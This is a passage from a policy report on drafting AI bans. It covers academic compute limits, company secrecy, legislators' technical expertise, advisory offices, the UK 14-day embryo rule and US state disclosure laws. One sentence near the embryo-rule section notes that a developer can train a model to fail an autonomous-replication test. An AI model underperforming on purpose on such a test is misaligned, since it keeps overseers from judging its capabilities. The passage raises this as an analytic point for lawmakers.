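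Most academics lack the computing power to train a frontier model. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% of respondents had no cloud budget. Even if those chips were H100s running at 40% of capacity, they would need about 200 years to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The US government's pilot program for sharing AI resources supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version, far less than the cost of one frontier model.

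*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best academic teams, but noted that academic work is more varied and often needs little computing. Testing what a finished model can do is usually much cheaper than training one, so universities can still do a lot of the work a drafter would find useful.

### Where AI researchers go

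Hiring is less one-sided than the figures on models suggest. In 2024, 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, universities or government, and 65% of them chose industry, down from 77% in 2022. The share fell mainly because the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, while the number who joined companies rose only from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI, which takes these numbers from a yearly survey by the Computing Research Association (CRA), thinks they are evidence against an academic "brain drain". Across all of computing, industry's share of new PhDs barely changed, from 60.4% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2025, at the 63 departments and schools that supplied figures every year, according to CRA's *Doctoral Programs*.

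Universities may still be losing the people whom companies most want. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a 2025 study that modeled career moves using nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as researchers with average citations who were ten years into theirs. Age must explain some of that difference, since younger people change jobs more often in most fields, but its effect would have to be very large to explain all of it.

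Hardly anyone goes into government. Of the 442 graduates in 2024, nine did, compared with three in 2022.

### What companies no longer publish

Universities still produce most of the open literature. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined 33,061 AI preprints from 2024 and found 15,027 with only academic authors and 1,902 with only industry authors. Academic output grew by about 22% in 2025. A drafter who needs published science can therefore consult thousands of independent researchers.

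The open literature contains less and less about how developers make the strongest models. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and released it as open source for only four. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source training code were about equal. For several of the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the public doesn't know the number of parameters, the amount of training data or how long training took. Outsiders need the first two to calculate training compute with the usual formula.

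When Epoch AI can't calculate a model's compute that way or from the hardware, it sometimes estimates it by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This works if all developers are about equally efficient. A company with unusually good training methods would appear to have used more compute than it did, so outsiders could think its model was above a legal threshold when it was below it.

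*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found that they reveal least about training data, training compute and what happens after release. Most publish test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. Outsiders also know little about how people use these systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and found that company research increasingly concentrates on the period before release. The companies hold the records of what happens after release.

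John Ioannidis's team at Stanford searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a paper, China Science Daily (2026) reports. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had led five or more papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their work, and large public companies such as Google. Many of the 317 probably sell ordinary software that uses AI and have little science to report. Even so, eight is a low number for a company that does as much research as OpenAI.

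AI companies stay silent in large part for commercial reasons. Ahmed, commenting on the study, said a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company gains little by disclosing a technical advance. The usual example is Google's 2017 transformer paper. Google patented parts of the technology, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla says nobody paid Google for it.

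Companies may also be holding back whole models. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models, and that some are debating whether to train new ones at all. Its source is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which is based on more than two dozen sources.

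While companies planned to sell their best models, outsiders saw them after a delay of some months. If a company keeps its best model for its own use, that delay could last indefinitely. A legislator who tried every product on the market before banning "hacking into computers" would still not know how the ban applied to the strongest systems, its intended targets.

### Checking an industry from outside

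In many industries, independent scientists can show that a company's claim is false without the company's help. In 2013 a small team at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen diesel cars with measuring equipment in the back, and in 2014 it reported that one had emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. California's air regulator had its own laboratory and confirmed the problem. Within about a year and a half of the university's results, Volkswagen admitted to installing software that cheated on emissions tests. The researchers could get the car and the instruments, so they didn't need to know how to build a diesel engine.

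Outside researchers can test a released AI model, and they often find things that its developer missed. But many of the proposed bans apply to training and internal use, where outsiders have no released model to test. Universities also can't build a comparable model to check whether a company's account is plausible. By contrast, the US government owns the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, even though contractors run them, so it doesn't depend on a company's willingness to explain what a warhead does.

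Ordinary legislative work also suffers when few outsiders have recent experience. A committee judging whether a threshold is sensible would like a witness who understands current training methods and has no financial stake in the answer. Engineers at the companies usually own shares in them, and professors may depend on them for computing power or research money. Even METR had free use of Anthropic's models. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as the companies recruit professors and students, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

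This problem would be worse in a criminal trial under one of the bans, because the defense could call the people who built the system, while the prosecution would have to find someone who understood it nearly as well but had never worked on it.

### How outsiders find out anyway

The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) writes in *Regulating AI Development* that "the knowledge required to build capable AI systems is published openly" and that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to start. His claim has some merit, particularly for models just behind the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the files of its R1 model in January 2025, along with a paper on how it trained the model to reason. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes its training data and code as well as its models. Stanford HAI notes that one of these models, with 32 billion parameters, matched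 xAI's far larger Grok 4 on several tests.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That delay would matter a lot to a spy or a competitor, but less to someone drafting a statute that should last for years. A drafter could test a proposed definition on open models, see where it fails, and assume that closed models are somewhat stronger. This works badly only when a company has found something that open developers haven't, as Anthropic apparently did when it advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations.

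Koonin's argument doesn't help supporters of a ban much, though. If the knowledge is everywhere, the forbidden activity is easier to define but much harder to stop. He concludes that no single country can limit AI development worldwide.

Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but under the companies' conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators may publish because of concerns about trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company trains its models would be valuable to rivals. But a company with the power to remove trade secrets from a report can also use it to remove embarrassing findings, and a legislator reading the report can't tell which kind of material was removed.

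Employees and former employees are the other main source. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee about long periods when hundreds of the company's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, a weakness no outside test would have shown. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers organizing against their own companies, so Congress should have no trouble finding people who want to talk. What they may say depends partly on their contracts and on whistleblower protections. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left two years ago may know how a company approaches safety rules but not how it trains its current models.

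Fortune reports that Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, one of the current employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Courts tend to give extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interest, and asking Congress to restrict your employer's main project is such a statement. The endorsements are decent evidence that some well-informed people are sincerely worried, but weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because the signers were not a random sample.

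### Writing a definition and judging one

Legislators can write some bans without frontier AI expertise. The data center moratorium requires knowledge of buildings and electricity, and the EU's new rule on sexual images responded to harm that anyone could see. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators generally target uses and effects and rely on technical proxies only sparingly. Legislators could then draw on what they know about hospitals, offices and schools. This approach doesn't suit a ban on superintelligence, whose supporters fear that the system could do its damage before anyone used it for anything.

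For those bans, the drafter needs to be able to judge a definition more than invent one. That means working out which existing systems the wording covers, how a company might avoid it, and how soon it will go out of date. This takes some technical knowledge, though less than building a model. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration didn't fully understand the risks of a piece of flight-control software, so it was wrongly classed as low-risk and avoided closer scrutiny. The software later played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

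Those engineers were specialists, but some of them lacked a fairly simple fact. In Boeing's original safety analysis, the software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. By the time airlines received the plane, the figure was 2.5 degrees. People drafting AI laws often lack similar facts, which they could use without knowing how to train a model. To know what a compute threshold covers, a legislature needs one number for each model. For a ban on abilities, it needs the latest internal test scores. The right length for a waiting period like the one in California's SB 27 depends on how much a new model speeds up research in its first weeks of internal use, which only the company can measure.

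In other cases the companies don't have the answer either, so a legislature that waits for them to reveal the right definition may never get one. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagree about whether perplexity is a good measure of progress. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that didn't yet exist. Nobody can say which traits "could lead to" superintelligence.

Legislators most need engineers to predict how a company would get around a rule. A lawyer might not think of using one model to generate training data so that the next needs a shorter training run, or of doing research on a model too small for the law to cover. Someone who has worked on large training runs would probably think of both within an afternoon. A legislature would need to hire only a handful of such people for a few weeks to look for loopholes in a draft before it becomes law, as banks pay hackers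 to look for weaknesses in their systems. They could show where the wording fails without revealing any company's secrets.

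## What legislators and their staff know, and who advises them

A few engineers with recent experience could find most of the loopholes in a draft ban, but someone in the legislature has to realize that the draft needs their review, find these engineers, and act on what they report. This takes three things, any of which a legislature can have without the others: members who understand the subject, an institution that can find out what its members don't know, and enough votes to act.

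The US House of Representatives has had knowledge about AI but has not acted on it. In December 2024 a bipartisan task force delivered a 273-page report on AI with more than 80 recommendations. A few months later, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who served on the task force, told the government technology news site MeriTalk that the Speaker hadn't appointed a successor to it and that no committee had yet taken up the reintroduced AI bills.

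In 2016 a group of senators drafted a bipartisan bill without understanding the technology it covered. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, the bill would have effectively banned end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that even the company carrying them can't read them. The senators wanted companies to hand over readable data when a court ordered it, which no company using such encryption could do. Outside specialists spotted the problem within days, and the bill never reached a vote. They could spot it because the mathematics of encryption is public, but outsiders would find it harder to correct a bad definition of automated AI research.

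An institution can also have good advisers and fail to consult them. Several congressional staffers told The Washington Times (2017) that Congress has extraordinary resources, but lazy colleagues ignore them and leave their research to lobbyists.

### What members know about AI

MeriTalk reports that in early 2026 Beyer guessed "maybe 25" of about 430 House members were following AI policy seriously. He blamed a lack of technical backgrounds, not a lack of seriousness. His guess is one member's impression and concerns attention more than knowledge. He may also have a high standard, since he enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies.

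Twenty-five well-informed members might be enough to write a good bill, because most members vote on texts that a few colleagues wrote. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, worked on the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and Beyer is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. Their training does not guarantee a precise statutory definition. Beyer's draft leaves the hardest definitions to CAISI, which may be a sensible choice by someone who knows how quickly definitions go out of date. By November 2026, Beyer and two colleagues had launched what his office calls the first congressional caucus focused on AI safety.

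Surveys of legislators mostly measure opinions or confidence. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that YouGov polled 108 British MPs in May 2023 and 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). People are poor judges of their own understanding, so the share who actually understood could be higher or lower than 23%. The survey is also out of date, since about half of today's MPs entered Parliament in the 2024 election.

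Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered its six questions in March 2026 used AI in their work. Among the Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI, while 28% of the Republicans favored federal regulation, 40% favored state regulation and 24% were undecided. Using a chatbot to summarize a bill teaches a legislator something about what AI can do, but very little about how to define a training run. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulation among local policymakers rose between 2022 and 2023, but it also didn't test what they knew.

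Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff to plan their training and found uneven knowledge and significant gaps on AI governance, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the international organization of parliaments. Nobody seems to have published a comparable assessment of members of Congress or the UK Parliament. A useful assessment would show each member a proposed ban and descriptions of five AI systems, then ask which systems the ban covers. Companies' lawyers might also disagree about some of the answers, and those disagreements would show where the ban's wording is weak.

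### Fewer staff to ask

Members rely on staff for most technical work, and Congress employs fewer staff than it used to. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, her written testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025, Beth Noveck said committee staff numbers were roughly 40% below their 1980 level. She also said in-house expertise had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s at Congress's three main support agencies: the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions; the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs; and the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost.

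Those totals are only loosely related to technical capacity. Many of the lost jobs at GAO belonged to auditors, who wouldn't have helped define a frontier model, and GAO's science team has grown while the agency as a whole has shrunk. The cuts to committees matter more, because committee staff negotiate the text of bills. The Brennan Center found that the House science committee lost nearly 45% of its staff between 1994 and 2016. The Congressional Research Service also stopped lending committees its specialists, who used to stay for as long as a committee was working on a bill.

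Noveck also pointed to *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Judges, who have no AI staff either, have since been more likely to decide what a vague definition means.

Senior staff have said they want better advice. *State of the Congress* (Goldschmidt, 2017) reports a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional offices. Of the 184 respondents, about 130 answered the questions on Congress's capacity. Among those, 81% called access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with it. Only 6% were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and consider legislation.

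The first pair of figures does not prove that Congress lacks expertise, though it is often cited as proof. Many of the respondents who were not "very satisfied" may still have been fairly satisfied. On a related question about whether staff had adequate skills, 15% were very satisfied and another 40% were somewhat satisfied. The survey also predates ChatGPT by six years and did not cover AI.

In later surveys, the share very satisfied with nonpartisan expertise rose from 12% in 2022 to 32% in 2023. Goldschmidt (2024), in *State of the Congress 2024*, attributes the improvement to recent reforms of Congress. It may be, but the change could also simply reflect who answered. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2022* (2022) drew on 128 specially chosen "Congressional Exemplars", while the 2023 survey went to more than 2,700 senior staff, of whom only 5% replied.

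### How legislators respond to expert information

Better advice helps only if legislators pay attention to it. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff 2023) reports an experiment in which two political scientists, working with an AI think tank, emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. The researchers randomly varied what each office received. Some emails offered a fact sheet, others told a story, such as that of a man wrongfully arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him, and a control group got only background on the think tank. The researchers then counted who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

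Relative to the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. If 5% of the control group had engaged (an invented figure), the other groups would have reached about 6.4% and 6.7%. The difference between expert information and stories is too small to mean much. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff (2024) note the dilemma in a later article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, that the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most.

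A click doesn't show that a legislator understood the fact sheet or voted differently because of it. The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran an experiment that measured legislators' positions on bills, which are closer to votes than clicks are. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and meeting about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random, so that he could compare a legislator's positions on bills with and without a briefing. The briefings influenced those positions. *Legislating while Learning*, his dissertation (Zelizer 2018), also examines how members take cues from colleagues, which would help a few informed members influence many others.

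Zelizer's results are encouraging for anyone who wants to brief legislators, but they don't show that legislators can tell good briefings from bad ones. A company lobbyist with a persuasive account of a compute threshold might have influenced them just as much.

For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and asked them to rank seven sources of advice. On average, legislators in both parties ranked academics second on ethical and social questions and third on security and competitiveness. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did and were about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI, so proposals to give legislatures better advisers may divide the parties. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and they may have been more interested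 in AI than their colleagues.

### Voting on subjects nobody has mastered

Obernolte told the AP that lawmakers regularly vote on complicated legal, financial, medical and scientific subjects, which is a good answer to people who think they are too ignorant to regulate AI. The AP article suggests comparing computers with the rules for Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs. Congress also had to legislate on steam engines and nuclear power, though few of its members were engineers.

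Hardly any members of Congress could explain the tax treatment of a foreign subsidiary, yet Congress can write laws about it because the Joint Committee on Taxation employs economists, lawyers and accountants who work out what a proposed wording would do and help to improve it. Congress has no equivalent for AI. Tax specialists can also draw on decades of court decisions and millions of tax returns, whereas AI companies hold much of the information an AI specialist would want. The comparison with tax therefore supports giving legislators expert help to write AI law more than it supports leaving things as they are.

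If a tax rule works badly, Congress can also correct it the following year, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence think they may not get a second attempt. Frazier (2026), in *Discussing AI Policy with House Rep. Begich*, calls Congress's slowness partly "a feature, not a bug", because dozens or even hundreds of hearings since 2023 have deepened the debate. Hearings educate members, though not always efficiently. In the first half of 2023, eight committees and subcommittees held at least ten hearings on AI, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023). No committee deals only with technology, so each group of members had to start from the basics.

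### Where advice comes from

Legislators can get technical advice from many sources, which differ in who funds them, how quickly they respond, and whether they will draft bill text.

| Source | Who pays | Usual speed | Wording for bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed 1995) | Congress | Often one to two years for a full study | Policy options, not bill text |
| GAO's science team | Congress | Much faster for short explainers than for full assessments, which can take a year or more | Not normally |
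| UK, German and European parliamentary offices | Their parliaments | A few months to more than a year | Not normally |
| Fellows in members' offices | Mostly foundations, sometimes with company money | Same day | They can help draft, usually without public credit |
| AI companies | The companies | Days | Yes |
| Campaign groups | Donors | Days or weeks | Yes, including whole bills |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the UK government | Yearly, with shorter updates | No |
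| UN scientific panel | The UN and voluntary contributions | Yearly | No |

Advisers who supply wording quickly usually want a particular result, and the most independent advisers tend to be slow and leave the wording to others. In Congress, nonpartisan lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn a member's instructions into legal text. They are very good at drafting, but the member's office has to tell them what a term like "automated AI research" should cover. If nobody in that office knows, it will probably rely on the first outside adviser who responds.

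### The Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to solve this problem. A committee chair would request a study, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve it. OTA's staff then assembled a panel of outside experts from industry, universities and elsewhere, and wrote a report that set out the options without recommending one. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years.

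OTA's work on the Clean Air Act was close to what the drafters of an AI ban need. According to the Brennan Center, its staff wrote a report on air pollution and then modeled the effects of different provisions for the House and Senate committees. A similar office could check a draft AI ban against a list of current models and planned training runs and report which ones the ban would cover. For models whose details are secret, the office would need the companies' cooperation or a law requiring them to provide the information.

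OTA cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government. Senator Chuck Grassley, a former member of its board, credited one study of a government computer purchase with saving $368 million, enough to run OTA for more than 16 years. Critics said its reports sometimes arrived after Congress had made up its mind. Such delays would be a more serious problem with AI, because a two-year study that began in December 2024 would only now be appearing, and its examples would be models that few people still use.

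GAO set up a science team in 2019 that has taken over some of this work. The team grew from 49 people to 157 by August 2023. In its first few years, it produced 46 assessments and short explainers and consulted 280 outside experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The team covers all of science and technology, so only some of its staff work on AI.

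Congress could afford more technical advice but lacks the will to fund it, and technical briefings would not change that. OTA's last budget would be about $45 million in today's dollars. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, which is still a tiny share of federal spending. Kosar notes that Congress can fund its own advisers at whatever level it likes, but that voters tend to think it already has too many staff.

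### Parliamentary offices in Europe

Germany still has a parliamentary technology assessment office, which a research institute in Karlsruhe runs under contract. Transformer reports that the office published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release. That shows an established office can move quickly when it already has staff and a budget.

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, mostly writes short, peer-reviewed briefings that take a few months to produce. The UK Parliament also has a database of more than 15,000 organizations that its committees can use to find witnesses without relying on lobbyists' suggestions. A panel of European Parliament members commissions longer studies, mainly from outside researchers.

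These offices have a different job from OTA's. In the UK and Germany, civil servants working for ministers draft most of the bills that pass, and in the EU the European Commission proposes the laws. Members of those parliaments mainly need to judge and amend definitions that others have written. A good four-page briefing can be enough for that, though it is less help to a backbencher who wants to write a ban from scratch.

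### Fellows, lobbyists and campaigners

Fellowship programs place technical people in congressional offices, typically for a year. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship are the best known in AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation runs one for conservative staff. The foundation's Samuel Hammond told Transformer about staffers who come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given no other direction. A fellow can help such an office by reading a draft definition the same day and pointing out, for example, that it would unintentionally cover spam filters.

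Critics object to some of the fellowship programs' funders. In 2023 a science association placed AI specialists in Senate offices with support from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Horizon's main early funder, Open Philanthropy, also funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. A member who relies on one adviser should know who pays that adviser's salary, though neither case is evidence that a particular fellow gave bad advice. Kosar thinks the programs are broadly good but asks why Congress doesn't hire these people itself.

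AI companies know the most about the technology and spend heavily on lobbying. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $6 million between them, according to Transformer. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's final budget in today's money, although Meta and Google also lobby about many other things. Lobbying can be useful to legislators, since a company's engineer may be the only person who can explain why a definition of training compute misses synthetic data. The company also has reason to stay credible with staff it will meet again, but much less reason to tell them about a loophole it plans to use.

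The Brennan Center gives an example of Congress relying on the seller. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras along the Mexican border. Boeing built the system, which never worked properly. Testimony submitted to Congress in 2007 said the system used "proven technology", although there was already evidence of technical trouble.

Companies also influence the wording of AI bills. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law included its own definition of recursive self-improvement. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislature to change SB 1047, and the legislature made several of the changes. One amendment that August replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a looser and more familiar legal standard.

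Some campaign groups have drafted entire laws, as ControlAI did for Alex Sobel's UK bill and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did for its proposed treaty. These groups answer quickly and usually have no product to sell, but their drafts tend to be as broad as the risks they fear. Some briefings include speakers with different interests. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a session where company leaders and other experts spoke alongside Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". One panelist, Robert Atkinson, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." A member choosing between conflicting answers would need some way to judge the reasons behind them.

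Groups with a stake in an AI law can help write it. This happened in Idaho in 2019, when the state regulated software that predicts whether a defendant can safely go home before trial. Such software threatened the companies that sell bail bonds, and the head of their trade association was central to drafting the bill, Jacobson and colleagues report. The bill originally required proof that the software was free from bias, but legislators disagreed about whether bias was a problem, and nobody had a practical way to certify its absence. Legislators dropped the requirement and kept a rule that the public could inspect how the software worked, without exceptions for trade secrets. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

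The bail companies had a selfish motive, but the final wording was clear enough to enforce, partly because of the committee hearings. There, a defense lawyers' group attacked the bill, and the American Civil Liberties Union described a case of bad software in Idaho's Medicaid program. A legislature can therefore make some use of biased advisers if they disagree with each other in public. This works less well when everyone who understands a technical point works for companies with the same interest.

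### International expert reports

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in late 2025 because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel, which must also summarize the evidence each year.

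Neither body recommends particular laws, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to accept the same account of the facts. The reports help a drafter answer a lobbyist who insists that a danger is imaginary, and they can show which claims researchers dispute. But a drafter can't use them to determine whether "material improvement" or "greatly accelerate" would cover a given model. The reports also rely largely on published evidence, so they add little to what outsiders already know about models that companies have not released.

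### The 14-day rule

The British limit on embryo research, which a peer recalled in the January 2026 Lords debate, dates from the early days of fertility treatment. In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization, and four years later the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on the new technology. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, but only one member, Anne McLaren, specialized in embryo development.

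McLaren explained to the others how an embryo grows. About 15 days after fertilization a faint line called the primitive streak appears, from which the body begins to take shape. Before then the embryo can still split into twins and has no trace of a nervous system. Witnesses suggested different limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists preferred 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, while the British Medical Association favored 14. The committee's 1984 report recommended 14 days and a criminal penalty for going beyond it. Three members wanted no research on embryos at all. The number was therefore a compromise informed by science, and no scientist could have calculated it. Warnock later said that one of its advantages was that everybody can count to 14.

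Parliament nearly banned embryo research altogether. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to do so, but it ran out of time. Scientists and patients' groups spent the next few years explaining the research to MPs, while a voluntary authority applied the 14-day limit. The government then gave Parliament two alternative clauses, one banning the research and one allowing it under license. In April 1990 MPs chose licensing by 364 to 193.

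The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears. It treats the streak as having appeared no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm were mixed, not counting any time the embryo spent frozen. The reason for the limit is biological, but a prosecutor needs only a laboratory's dated records to show that it was exceeded. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison.

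For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. Two teams came close only in 2016, when they reached 12 or 13 days. The number 14 was never in doubt, but the Act's definition of an embryo, which had seemed obvious in 1990, was challenged in court much sooner. The Act described an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete", but cloning can produce one without fertilization. In 2001 a campaign group persuaded the High Court that the Act didn't cover cloned embryos. Parliament rushed through an emergency law against using them to produce a baby, and higher courts later decided that the Act had covered them all along.

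The embryo limit worked partly because it counts days from an event that leaves a record, and the 60-day waiting period in California's SB 27 does the same. However, embryos develop at about the same speed in every laboratory. An AI company that works twice as fast as it did last year gets twice as much done in 60 days, so the legislature would have to keep changing the number.

AI also has no known equivalent of the primitive streak, because researchers haven't found a visible stage of training after which a model becomes dangerous. Any number a legislature picks will therefore be a less direct measure of what it cares about than the limit on embryo research is. Autonomous replication might serve as a landmark, but it would be less reliable than the primitive streak because a developer can train a model to fail the test.

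Each year it becomes harder to set a limit that disrupts as little existing work as the British one did. When the 10^26 threshold first appeared in 2023, no known model had reached it, and a ban at that level would not have stopped anyone's current work. Legislators could still forbid something that companies don't yet do, such as research with no human involvement. Parliament took six years to enact Warnock's proposal. If Mowshowitz is right that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, Congress would have to move much faster to ban such research before companies start it.

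The biggest difference is what happens if the number is wrong. A limit of 17 days would have offended more people, but it wouldn't have put anyone in danger. Parliament set the limit where it thought research should stop out of respect for the embryo, and any clear line nearby would have served that purpose. A ban on dangerous AI has to prevent an accident or an attack, so a threshold six times too high could allow the system it was meant to stop.

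## What disclosure laws let legislators see

Parliament could set a 14-day limit on embryo research partly because embryologists had published what happens on each of those days. AI companies publish far less about their models, so some researchers and lawmakers want companies to report what their systems can do before legislators use those reports to decide what to ban. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that begin to require such reports.

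### The case for disclosure first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the fullest case for starting with transparency. It argues that transparency helps a government check AI products before buying them, design better rules, and aim its limited enforcement staff at the right companies. It calls such measures "evidence-generating". AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The California report took no position on any bill, so the case for a later ban extends its argument beyond what it recommended.

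One objection is that the evidence may arrive after the harm. The report acknowledges this "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Early action on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting may leave society unprepared. The report's examples show how slowly governments learn. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. Specialists had been writing about weak computer security since the 1970s, yet in 1988 a student's runaway program reached 5–10% of computers on the internet within a day, and many of the weaknesses remained long afterwards. Society withstood those delays, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence doubt that it could withstand another.

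The experts reply that evidence can exist before any harm has happened. People can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode, and tests and simulations can give similar warnings about AI. This reply is good for hacking, where skill grows in stages that testers can see, but weaker for an ability that might appear suddenly in a model that only its developer has used.

A legislature could also pass a crude ban now and use the companies' reports to correct it later, as long as the reports contain the right facts and reach the people drafting the law.

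### What a company reports, and to whom

Suppose a company large enough to fall under the heavier duties in California's SB 53 finishes a model in March, uses it internally for six months and releases it in September.

The company must first have published a safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects for the framework to cover, including how the company decides whether a model's ability is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

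From March to September, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In September it must publish a report on the model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If a "critical safety incident" occurs at any point, the company must report it to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

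Nothing in this sequence requires the company to state how much computing power it used, even though that number helps determine whether the law applies.

New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a company must describe its precautions "in detail", report incidents within 72 hours, and get the state's agreement to any schedule other than quarterly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. From 2028 it requires a yearly audit by an outside firm, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as one of the law's most distinctive features.

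| Information | The public | A state agency | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and release report | Yes, with redactions | Same version | Same version |
| Report of a particular incident | No | Yes | If an official passes it on |
| Summary of risks from internal use | No | Yes | New York's office may pass it on; California and Illinois have no such clause |
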